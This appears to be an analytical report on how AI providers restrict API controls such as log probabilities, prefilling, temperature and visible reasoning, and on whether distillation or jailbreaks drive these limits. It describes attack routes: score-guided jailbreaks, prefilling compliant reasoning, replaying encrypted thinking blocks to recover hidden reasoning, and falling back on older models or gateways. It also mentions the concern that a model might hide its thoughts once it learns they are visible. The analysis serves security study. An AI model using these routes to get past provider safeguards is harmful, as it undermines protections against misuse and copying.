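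Outsiders can't easily check these claims. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the three companies based on IP addresses, payment methods, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. Fortune (2026) reported the claims as allegations. Anthropic also used the post to argue for export controls on advanced chips, so it had a political reason to stress how much its rivals depend on American models. Anthropic counted the exchanges but didn't measure how much they improved anyone's model. When it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, which suggests that MiniMax, at least, found the exchanges valuable.

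According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to the House Select Committee on China, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs.

Anthropic's post doesn't mention log probabilities. As far as the record shows, the company has never offered them publicly, so the three campaigns must have relied on text. The campaigns are good evidence that withholding log probabilities doesn't prevent large-scale attempts at distillation. Withholding them may still make such attempts less efficient, but a well-funded company can bear some added cost. If each of the 16 million exchanges had produced 1,000 tokens at Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million tokens, the output would have cost $400,000.

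The campaigns also show how copiers respond when a provider hides its model's reasoning. Anthropic says that DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, and that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning in a later phase of its campaign. Reasoning written afterwards may differ from the reasoning that produced the answer, but a student model can still learn from it if the steps lead to right answers. Hiding the reasoning therefore forces a copier to do more work and perhaps accept worse data, though Anthropic doesn't say how much worse.

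In the same post, Anthropic said it was developing changes to its products, API and models that would make outputs less useful for distillation. Over the next seven months, it introduced several restrictions on reasoning.

### From visible reasoning to summaries

When Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, it made the model's raw reasoning visible so that users could check answers and researchers could look for signs of deception. It encrypted parts of the reasoning only in rare cases, when they contained potentially harmful material. Anthropic's post *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) warns that attackers might study the reasoning to design better jailbreaks, and that a model that learned its thoughts were visible might start to hide some of them. The post doesn't mention copying.

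The restrictions then came in this order:

| Date | Change | Reason that Anthropic gives |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude 4 models return a summary of their reasoning | "Preventing misuse" |
| March 16, 2026 | Customers can leave out the summary too | Faster responses |
| June 9, 2026 | Claude Fable 5 can refuse a request as "reasoning_extraction" | Terms against reverse engineering and duplicating outputs |
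| September 1, 2026 | Less capable models can't read Fable 5.1's thinking blocks | Hindering distillation |
| September 1, 2026 | The API checks that nothing before a Fable 5.1 thinking block has changed | Hindering distillation, and preventing replay under other instructions |

A separate model writes the summaries, which keep the key ideas but lose the exact wording and presumably many of the false starts. This hides very little on an easy problem, such as the example of 1071 and 462, where the summary contains every step of the method. On a hard problem, a student model might learn more from seeing which approaches the teacher tried and abandoned.

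It is unclear whether the summaries were meant to prevent jailbreaks or copying. By October 2025, Anthropic was giving "preventing misuse" as the reason, which could cover both. Three months before the summaries appeared, the company had named jailbreaks as a risk of visible reasoning and had not mentioned copying, which slightly favours the jailbreak explanation. Its later statements favour copying, but it may have adopted that reason after introducing the summaries.

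The March change was optional at first, so it wasn't a restriction. Anthropic has since made empty thinking blocks the default on newer models. Customers can still ask for the summary, but no setting returns the raw reasoning.

### Refusing to write the reasoning out

When a provider hides a model's reasoning, someone trying to copy the model can ask it to repeat that reasoning in the visible answer. A classifier checks for such requests under the "reasoning_extraction" category. Anthropic introduced the category on Fable 5, citing its terms of service, which restrict reverse engineering and the duplication of model outputs. The category now also covers Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2.

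Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists prompts that commonly trigger it. They include a scratchpad that the model must fill in before answering, a field for reasoning in JSON output or a tool's input, and a request to repeat the reasoning word for word. Customers can still ask for a short explanation, the evidence for a result or a summary of what the model did.

Developers often have innocent reasons to ask a model to show its work, so this restriction affects some of them too. For example, a developer who follows OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.2 and asks a recent Claude model to outline its steps may get a refusal.

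Anthropic treats these refusals more strictly than some others. For certain categories, a customer can have the API retry a refused request on another Claude model, but Anthropic recommends no substitute for "reasoning_extraction". It also charges for these requests, even if the model has written nothing, to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards "at scale". The charge alone is unlikely to deter a company, because a million refused requests of 400 tokens each would cost $4,000 at Fable 5.1's price of $10 per million input tokens.

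The billing rules also confirm what the category is for. Anthropic's developer documentation lists biology, "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction" as the categories it charges for. In a help page for ordinary users, Anthropic lists biology, frontier model development and distillation. It evidently regards "reasoning_extraction" as its distillation classifier. ("frontier_llm" covers requests that could help someone develop a competing AI model, which Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict.)

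### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Anthropic's servers send the full reasoning to the customer even though the customer can't read it. Cryptographer Matthew Green's blog post *Let’s talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains why. In many setups the server doesn't store the conversation between requests, so the customer's program has to send all of it back each time. That must include the model's earlier reasoning if the model is to continue it. The provider encrypts the reasoning, and the server decrypts it when it comes back.

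Encryption stopped customers from reading or altering a block, but not from sending it back in a different conversation. By August 11, 2026, researchers had built on Green's post. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that they recovered hidden reasoning from blocks issued by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic's new check addresses this weakness. When a customer returns a thinking block, the server compares the system prompt, the list of tools and all earlier messages with those that preceded the block when Claude wrote it. Customers can add messages at the end, but changing a word in an earlier message or updating the time of day in the system prompt invalidates every later block. Each block also records the one before it, so a customer can remove blocks from the start of a conversation, but removing one from the middle invalidates those that follow.

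By default, Anthropic's API returns an error if a block is invalid. Customers can choose to have the API drop the affected blocks instead, and Claude then continues without that part of its earlier reasoning.

On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the check applies by default only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026, so a copier with an older account can avoid it on these four models. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it applies to every account. *Preserved thinking*, Anthropic's help page about the change, says the company began with new accounts because most distillation-related abuse comes from them. This fits Anthropic's description of copiers who replace banned accounts with new ones. OpenRouter says that for customers who reach Fable 5.1 through a gateway, enforcement depends on which company serves the request.

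Anthropic also limits which models and accounts can use a reasoning block. A model can read blocks only from certain other models, and reasoning generally can't pass from a more capable model to a less capable one. For example, Opus 5.5 can read blocks from Opus 5 but not from Fable 5.1. Anthropic describes this as a measure against distillation, because less capable models have weaker safeguards. On Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a block also works only in the account that created it or a linked account. Anthropic says this protects private information in leaked transcripts and makes it harder for copiers to move their material to new accounts after a ban. The API drops blocks that break either limit without returning an error.

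The check also affects honest developers. Many programs shorten long conversations by replacing old messages with a summary, and the check now rejects the result if they also keep later thinking blocks. Anthropic offers its own summarising feature as a replacement. It warns that dropping thinking blocks can significantly increase the number of tokens the model produces, which the customer pays for.

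This check's link to distillation is graded "confirmed" because Anthropic calls editing earlier turns a "common and publicly documented technique" among copiers and says the check is a response to it. Its link to *Stealing Reasoning Traces* is graded only "plausible from timing and fit", because the check removes the weakness the researchers describe but Anthropic doesn't name them. The label that developers use to control the check contains the date August 1, ten days before Green announced the working attack. Anthropic was therefore probably already working on the check, perhaps because of Green's original post in May, a private warning from the researchers, or abuse it had seen itself.

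### Whether customers can write Claude's reasoning

Someone attempting a jailbreak might want to prefill Claude's reasoning with a thought in which the model decides to comply. The restrictions of 2026 are mostly irrelevant to this, because encryption had already prevented it. The API uses the encrypted copy of a reasoning block to verify that Claude wrote it. If a customer adds text to a block that Anthropic returned empty, the server ignores the added text and uses the encrypted original. Customers also can't edit or rearrange the blocks in Claude's latest turn. Anthropic required customers to return blocks unmodified as early as Claude Sonnet 3.7, and said this was to maintain the continuity of the model's reasoning.

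The new check closes a narrower gap. Claude might conclude that a request is acceptable under one system prompt, and a customer could then change the prompt and keep the conclusion. Claude would have written the reasoning itself, but under a different prompt. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, one purpose of the check is to keep reasoning from one set of instructions from reappearing under another, "potentially adversarial" set. That wording is broad enough to cover both jailbreaks and attempts to expose the reasoning. The company doesn't say that it wants to stop customers from writing Claude's thoughts.

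The other measures don't prevent insertion. Summaries and "reasoning_extraction" refusals limit what a customer can read, and the rules on models and accounts limit where a genuine block can be used. A customer can still put invented reasoning into a forged earlier turn as ordinary text, as long as no later thinking block depends on it.

### Copying or jailbreaks

The locks on reasoning make far more sense as protection against copying than against jailbreaks. They limit what leaves the model but do little to stop a customer from steering it, which is mainly what a jailbreak depends on. Visible reasoning could help someone refine a jailbreak, as Anthropic feared in 2025, but that wouldn't explain why the company ties reasoning blocks to accounts or looks for traffic from coordinated groups of accounts.

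Providers more likely removed prefilling to prevent jailbreaks than to prevent distillation, because someone copying a model can collect millions of ordinary answers without choosing their first words.

Preventing distillation is a poor explanation for fixed sampling settings. Anthropic and OpenAI now require temperature 1 on many models. Under the cross-entropy formula, that temperature gives a student model the most faithful samples of its teacher. If the companies had wanted to hinder distillation by changing the temperature, they would have chosen a different value.

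Log probabilities help both people who want to copy a model and people running a score-guided search. A wish to stop either group doesn't fit OpenAI's decision to return log probabilities again on some models when reasoning is off.

Forced tool use might also have exposed some reasoning. OpenRouter says that forcing a tool call on a model that always thinks makes it skip its thinking and "squeeze its working-out into the tool arguments", which the customer can read. Anthropic withdrew forced tool use on Fable 5.1 the same day it introduced the thinking-block check, so it may have wanted to stop customers from seeing reasoning this way. But OpenRouter describes the problem as one of quality, because the model fills in a tool's arguments better after it has thought. Either reason explains the withdrawal better than preventing jailbreaks does, and quality is the simpler explanation.

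## Where the controls remain available

An attacker who loses a control on one model can look for it on another model, or find another way to reach the same model. A restriction therefore protects more when it closes more of these alternatives. In August 2026, for example, Google no longer returned log probabilities for Gemini 3.6 Flash but still returned them for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### How to check coverage

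A company that sells four models through its own API and three cloud platforms has 16 combinations of model and seller. A control may work in some but not others, and an announcement may cover only one.

An attacker will use the cheapest combination of model and controls that works. In an invented example, an attack costs $1 with prefilling on the newest model, $5 with prefilling on an older one, and $200 without prefilling. If the provider blocks prefilling only on the newest model, the cost rises to $5. It rises to $200 only if the provider also blocks prefilling on the older model. This assumes the attacker would accept the older model's answer.

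A tester can start with the documentation, but it can be out of date, so a harmless test request is also useful. The server may apply the setting, return an error, or accept the setting and ignore it. The last case is easy to miss because the request succeeds. To check for prefilling, a tester can send the first half of a harmless sentence as the start of the model's answer and see whether the model completes it. To check for log probabilities, the tester only needs to see whether the response contains them. The result should include the date of the test, since providers sometimes change these rules without announcing it.

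### Google's log probabilities

Google sells Gemini through the Gemini API and, separately, through Vertex AI, its cloud platform. The two have often had different rules.

At first, Google allowed very few requests for log probabilities. In *Get logprobs at output token level*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a customer using Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a daily limit after three requests. In April 2025, Google Cloud's *Generate content with the Gemini API in Vertex AI* listed a limit of one request per day, with up to five alternatives per token, on Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.0 Flash-Lite. That is far too few for a score-guided attack, but also for any business. Google still called the feature a preview, so the limit may only have reflected unfinished work.

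Google officially launched log probabilities on Vertex AI in July 2025, with up to 20 alternatives, and demonstrated them on Gemini 2.5 Flash. For a few months, customers could also get them through the Gemini API. Users in the thread *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models* reported that the Gemini API began rejecting these requests for 2.5 Flash around October 24. One user found that 2.0 Flash still returned log probabilities, and another got them for 2.5 Pro by switching to Vertex AI. Nobody in the thread had seen an announcement.

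Vertex AI continued to return log probabilities for some Gemini 3 models until early 2026. In the thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a customer reported that the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had stopped returning them that day. Google released the 3.1 Pro preview on February 19, 2026, and the thread existed by April, so the change happened between those dates. Hsiao's table, which dates the loss of log probabilities to Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025, therefore seems to be right only about the Gemini API.

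By August 2026, the withdrawal covered both services. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt reported getting no log probabilities from either model on either service. Someone apparently on Google's staff replied that this was working as intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them for 2.5 Flash, so the loss on 2.5 that a user reported in the earlier thread was probably temporary or limited to some customers.

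At the end of October 2026, Google Cloud's reference page *Generate content with the Gemini API* still described the log probability setting, with 1 to 20 alternatives and no daily limit, and didn't say that Gemini 3 models reject it. The page also didn't say whether Gemini 4 supports the setting, and it remains unclear whether Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released on October 13, returns log probabilities.

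Google's newer Interactions API, launched in December 2025, has no log probability setting. LossFunctionary asked about this in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)* and was told that Google had simplified the API by removing "candidates", the alternative answers that a single request could return. The older API stores log probabilities inside each candidate, so removing candidates may have removed them too. The grade for this omission is "another reason stated".

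The claim that jailbreaks prompted Google to withdraw log probabilities on Gemini 3 is graded "no evidence". Google launched log probabilities 17 months after researchers published score-guided attacks, and gave customers as many alternative tokens as OpenAI did. The forum reply says the withdrawal was intentional but gives no reason.

### Google's limits on prefilling and temperature

Google restricted prefilling and the sampling controls later, and did so together. On July 21, 2026, the day it released Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, it deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k. Google tells customers moving to either model to remove these settings and any prefilled model turns from their requests.

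Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says that the server ignores a custom temperature, top-p or top-k, but returns an error if the customer sets a repetition penalty or ends the conversation with a turn written for the model. Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* says that 3.7 Flash also ignores the three sampling controls. Google earlier advised customers to leave the temperature at 1.0, and on these two models they now have to. Gemini 3 models up to 3.5 Flash have a documented temperature range of 0 to 2.

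Google suggests using the thinking level and a schema to make answers more predictable. A schema can restrict a classifier to its permitted labels, but the thinking level is a poor substitute for a low temperature because it changes how much the model reasons, not how randomly it picks each token.

For Gemini 4, Google offers a replacement for one harmless use of prefilling, continuing an answer that was cut off. When a long answer reaches the limit for one request, the server returns a continuation token, a string that the customer can't read. The customer resends the original request with this token, and the model continues from where it stopped, up to about a million tokens in total. Google tells customers not to add the unfinished text themselves. Because the customer doesn't choose any of the answer's words, the feature should be of little use to someone who wants to write a compliant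 opening for the model.

Google doesn't appear to have linked its block on prefilling to attacks. The block came two years after the first attack results on Claude and five months after Anthropic's own block, and it removes what those attacks need, so the link is "plausible from timing and fit", but only barely. Google dropped the sampling controls and repetition penalties at the same time, and a general simplification would explain all of these changes.

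### Comparing the providers

OpenAI's older completions endpoint continued any text a customer sent, including the start of an answer. OpenAI's chat API probably never offered this as a feature. Anthropic's old claim that prefilling was unique to Claude suggests as much, but a company's advertising is weak evidence about its rivals. The claim was not true for long, since Gemini models accepted prefilled turns until 2026.

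The dates in this table show how recent the evidence is, not when each rule began:

| Provider | Log probabilities | Logit bias | Prefill | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At effort "none" on GPT-6 Sol and Luna; refused on GPT-6 Astra (2026) | Refused from o1 to GPT-5 (2025); unclear since | Probably never offered in the chat API (undated) | At effort "none" on GPT-6 Sol and Luna; refused on GPT-6 Astra (2026) |
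| Anthropic | Apparently never offered publicly (2026) | Ignored in requests made with OpenAI's software (2026) | Refused since Opus 4.6 (October 2026) | Fixed at 1 since Opus 4.7 (October 2026) |
| Google, Gemini API | None on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash (August 2026); refused on 2.5 Flash (October 2025) | No such setting (undated) | Refused on 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite (July 2026) | Deprecated (July 2026) |
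| Google, Vertex AI | None on Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash; probably still available on 2.5 Flash (August 2026) | No such setting (October 2026) | Refused on 3.6 Flash (July 2026) | 0 to 2 on Gemini 3 models up to 3.5 Flash (October 2026); ignored on 3.6 and 3.7 Flash (August 2026) |

The table doesn't cover xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral or Cohere, so one of them may offer a control that the three companies in the table refuse. DeepSeek and Mistral have both offered a form of prefilling, which DeepSeek calls prefix completion. Sitawarin and colleagues found log probabilities at Cohere in early 2024, but that finding is too old to show what Cohere offers now. DeepSeek and Mistral also publish the weights of many of their models, so their API rules matter less than those of the three companies in the table.

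### Older models and how they disappear

Providers usually restrict a control on new models and leave it available on older ones. Users who need the control can keep using the older models until the provider retires them.

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on June 15, 2026, and Opus 4.1 on August 5. All three came out before it blocked prefilling and stopped developers from changing the temperature, so the retirements left fewer models with these controls. But in June 2026, Anthropic still listed Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which also predate the block on prefilling, among the models that supported one of its tools.

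Anthropic's retirement notices apply to requests "on the Claude API", so readers have to check each cloud platform separately to see whether it still sells a retired model. Amazon publishes its own dates. According to AWS's *Claude Opus 4.7*, that model will stay on Amazon's Bedrock service until at least April 16, 2027, a year after its launch.

Google has restricted these controls on the Gemini API in three ways. On June 1, 2026, it shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the last models on the API that had returned log probabilities.

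Google kept the Gemini 2.5 models running, but since September 18, 2026, only customers who have actively used them in the past can access them. Google says it did this to preserve capacity, so it wasn't a security measure. New customers still can't use Gemini 2.5 to get settings that newer models don't support. Google announced the limit in its Gemini API notes and didn't say whether it also applies to Vertex AI, where log probabilities on the 2.5 models had been easier to get.

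Google's third method is to redirect requests. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.6 Flash. A program that requests 3.5 Flash at temperature 0 keeps working, but 3.6 Flash ignores the temperature. If the program uses prefilling, it should now get an error. Customers can therefore lose these controls without changing their programs and without Google adding a new rule.

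Retiring models also makes restrictions harder to study, because outsiders can no longer use those models to compare attacks with and without a control. Anthropic lets researchers apply for continued access to the retired models through its External Researcher Access Program. If the models keep their old settings there, an approved researcher could still measure how much prefilling helps attacks on Opus 4.1. Such a programme is much less useful to attackers, because they would have to identify themselves to the provider.

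### The same model from another seller

Anthropic's newer models are also available from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but using a model through a cloud platform mostly doesn't seem to avoid its restrictions. AWS says that Bedrock doesn't support temperature, top-p or top-k from Opus 4.7 on. Microsoft likewise lists settings that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support.

Claude's block on prefilling also applied on Google's cloud. In *Bug*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users of Google's coding tool Antigravity reported that long tasks on Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended with an error about the model not supporting prefilling, though they hadn't tried to prefill anything. The user who started the thread suspected that Antigravity had left an unfinished answer at the end of the conversation, which the server then treated as a prefill. That user lost 130 paid credits, and another reported losing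 500.

The two Google services are an exception. For some months in late 2025, Vertex AI returned log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 while the Gemini API rejected requests for them. A seller's rules can also differ when the seller itself runs the checks behind a restriction, as with the enforcement of Anthropic's thinking-block check on Fable 5.1.

Gateways can make a control look more or less available than it is. OpenRouter ignores the temperature setting on Opus 4.7 without returning an error, so the setting appears to work. Bifrost, another gateway, silently ignores logit bias and log probability settings in requests to Gemini. Google did return log probabilities for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model used in the example request in Bifrost's documentation. A customer who tested that model only through Bifrost would have wrongly concluded that Google withheld them.

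A gateway that only forwards requests can make a provider's restrictions stricter, but it can't restore a control that the provider's server refuses. To find out what the provider allows, a tester has to send the request to the provider directly.

### Why open-weight models keep every control

Anyone who runs an open-weight model also runs the loop that generates its text. After each step, their computer holds the logits for the whole vocabulary. Converting them to log probabilities, adding a bias or changing the temperature takes a few lines of code, and prefilling means adding words to the text before the next step. The developer can't withdraw these controls later, because people already have the weights.

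In April 2026, while Google was withdrawing log probabilities from Gemini, it released Gemma 4, an open-weight family that includes a 31-billion-parameter model. At two bytes per parameter, the model's weights take up about 62 gigabytes, which fits on a rented server but not on most laptops. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter reduces this to about 16 gigabytes but lowers quality somewhat.

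Only the person running an open-weight model has full control over these settings. A company that hosts the model for others can withhold log probabilities or fix the temperature, as any other provider can. Chauvin and colleagues found that many hosts on OpenRouter don't return log probabilities. An attacker who wants every control may therefore have to pay for hardware and learn to run the model.

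How well an open-weight model can replace a closed one depends on the task. If an open-weight model can already write a convincing phishing email, removing prefilling from a stronger closed model does little to stop people from producing such emails. If only the closed model can find a certain kind of software flaw, an open-weight model can't replace it for that task, whatever settings the open-weight model allows. The average gap between open and closed models on general benchmarks is a poor guide, because a model can be far behind overall and still be good enough for one harmful purpose. A provider should test whether open-weight models can do the specific thing it wants to prevent.

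### What a single provider can protect

A provider has the most control over secrets that exist only in its own model. Log probabilities from Gemini, or a copy of Gemma, don't help someone extract the last layer of a particular OpenAI model. To protect that layer, OpenAI only has to restrict the controls on every service that sells that model. The number of such services is manageable, and evidence from the cloud platforms suggests that restrictions usually apply there too.

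Distillation is harder to prevent across the industry than for a single provider. Anthropic can make Claude's reasoning harder to copy, but a company that wants training data can collect it from another strong model. Anthropic still benefits, because its main concern is presumably that rivals don't train on Claude.

A single provider can do the least to prevent jailbreaks for information that many models can supply. Restricting its model denies attackers only what that model does better than the alternatives, including the provider's own older models. This is a reason to restrict the most capable model first, as Anthropic and Google have both tended to do with new releases. The older models that keep their controls are usually weaker, so the answers attackers can get from them are usually less dangerous.

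Older models can also help an attacker because a prompt developed on one model sometimes works on another. In 2024, strings found on GPT-4 worked on several Claude models. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.6 Flash come from the same company and may have more in common than GPT-4 and Claude did. Google could test whether prompts transfer between them by developing prompts with the log probabilities of 2.5 Flash and trying them on 3.6 Flash. If many worked, withholding log probabilities on the new model would offer little protection while the old one still returned them.
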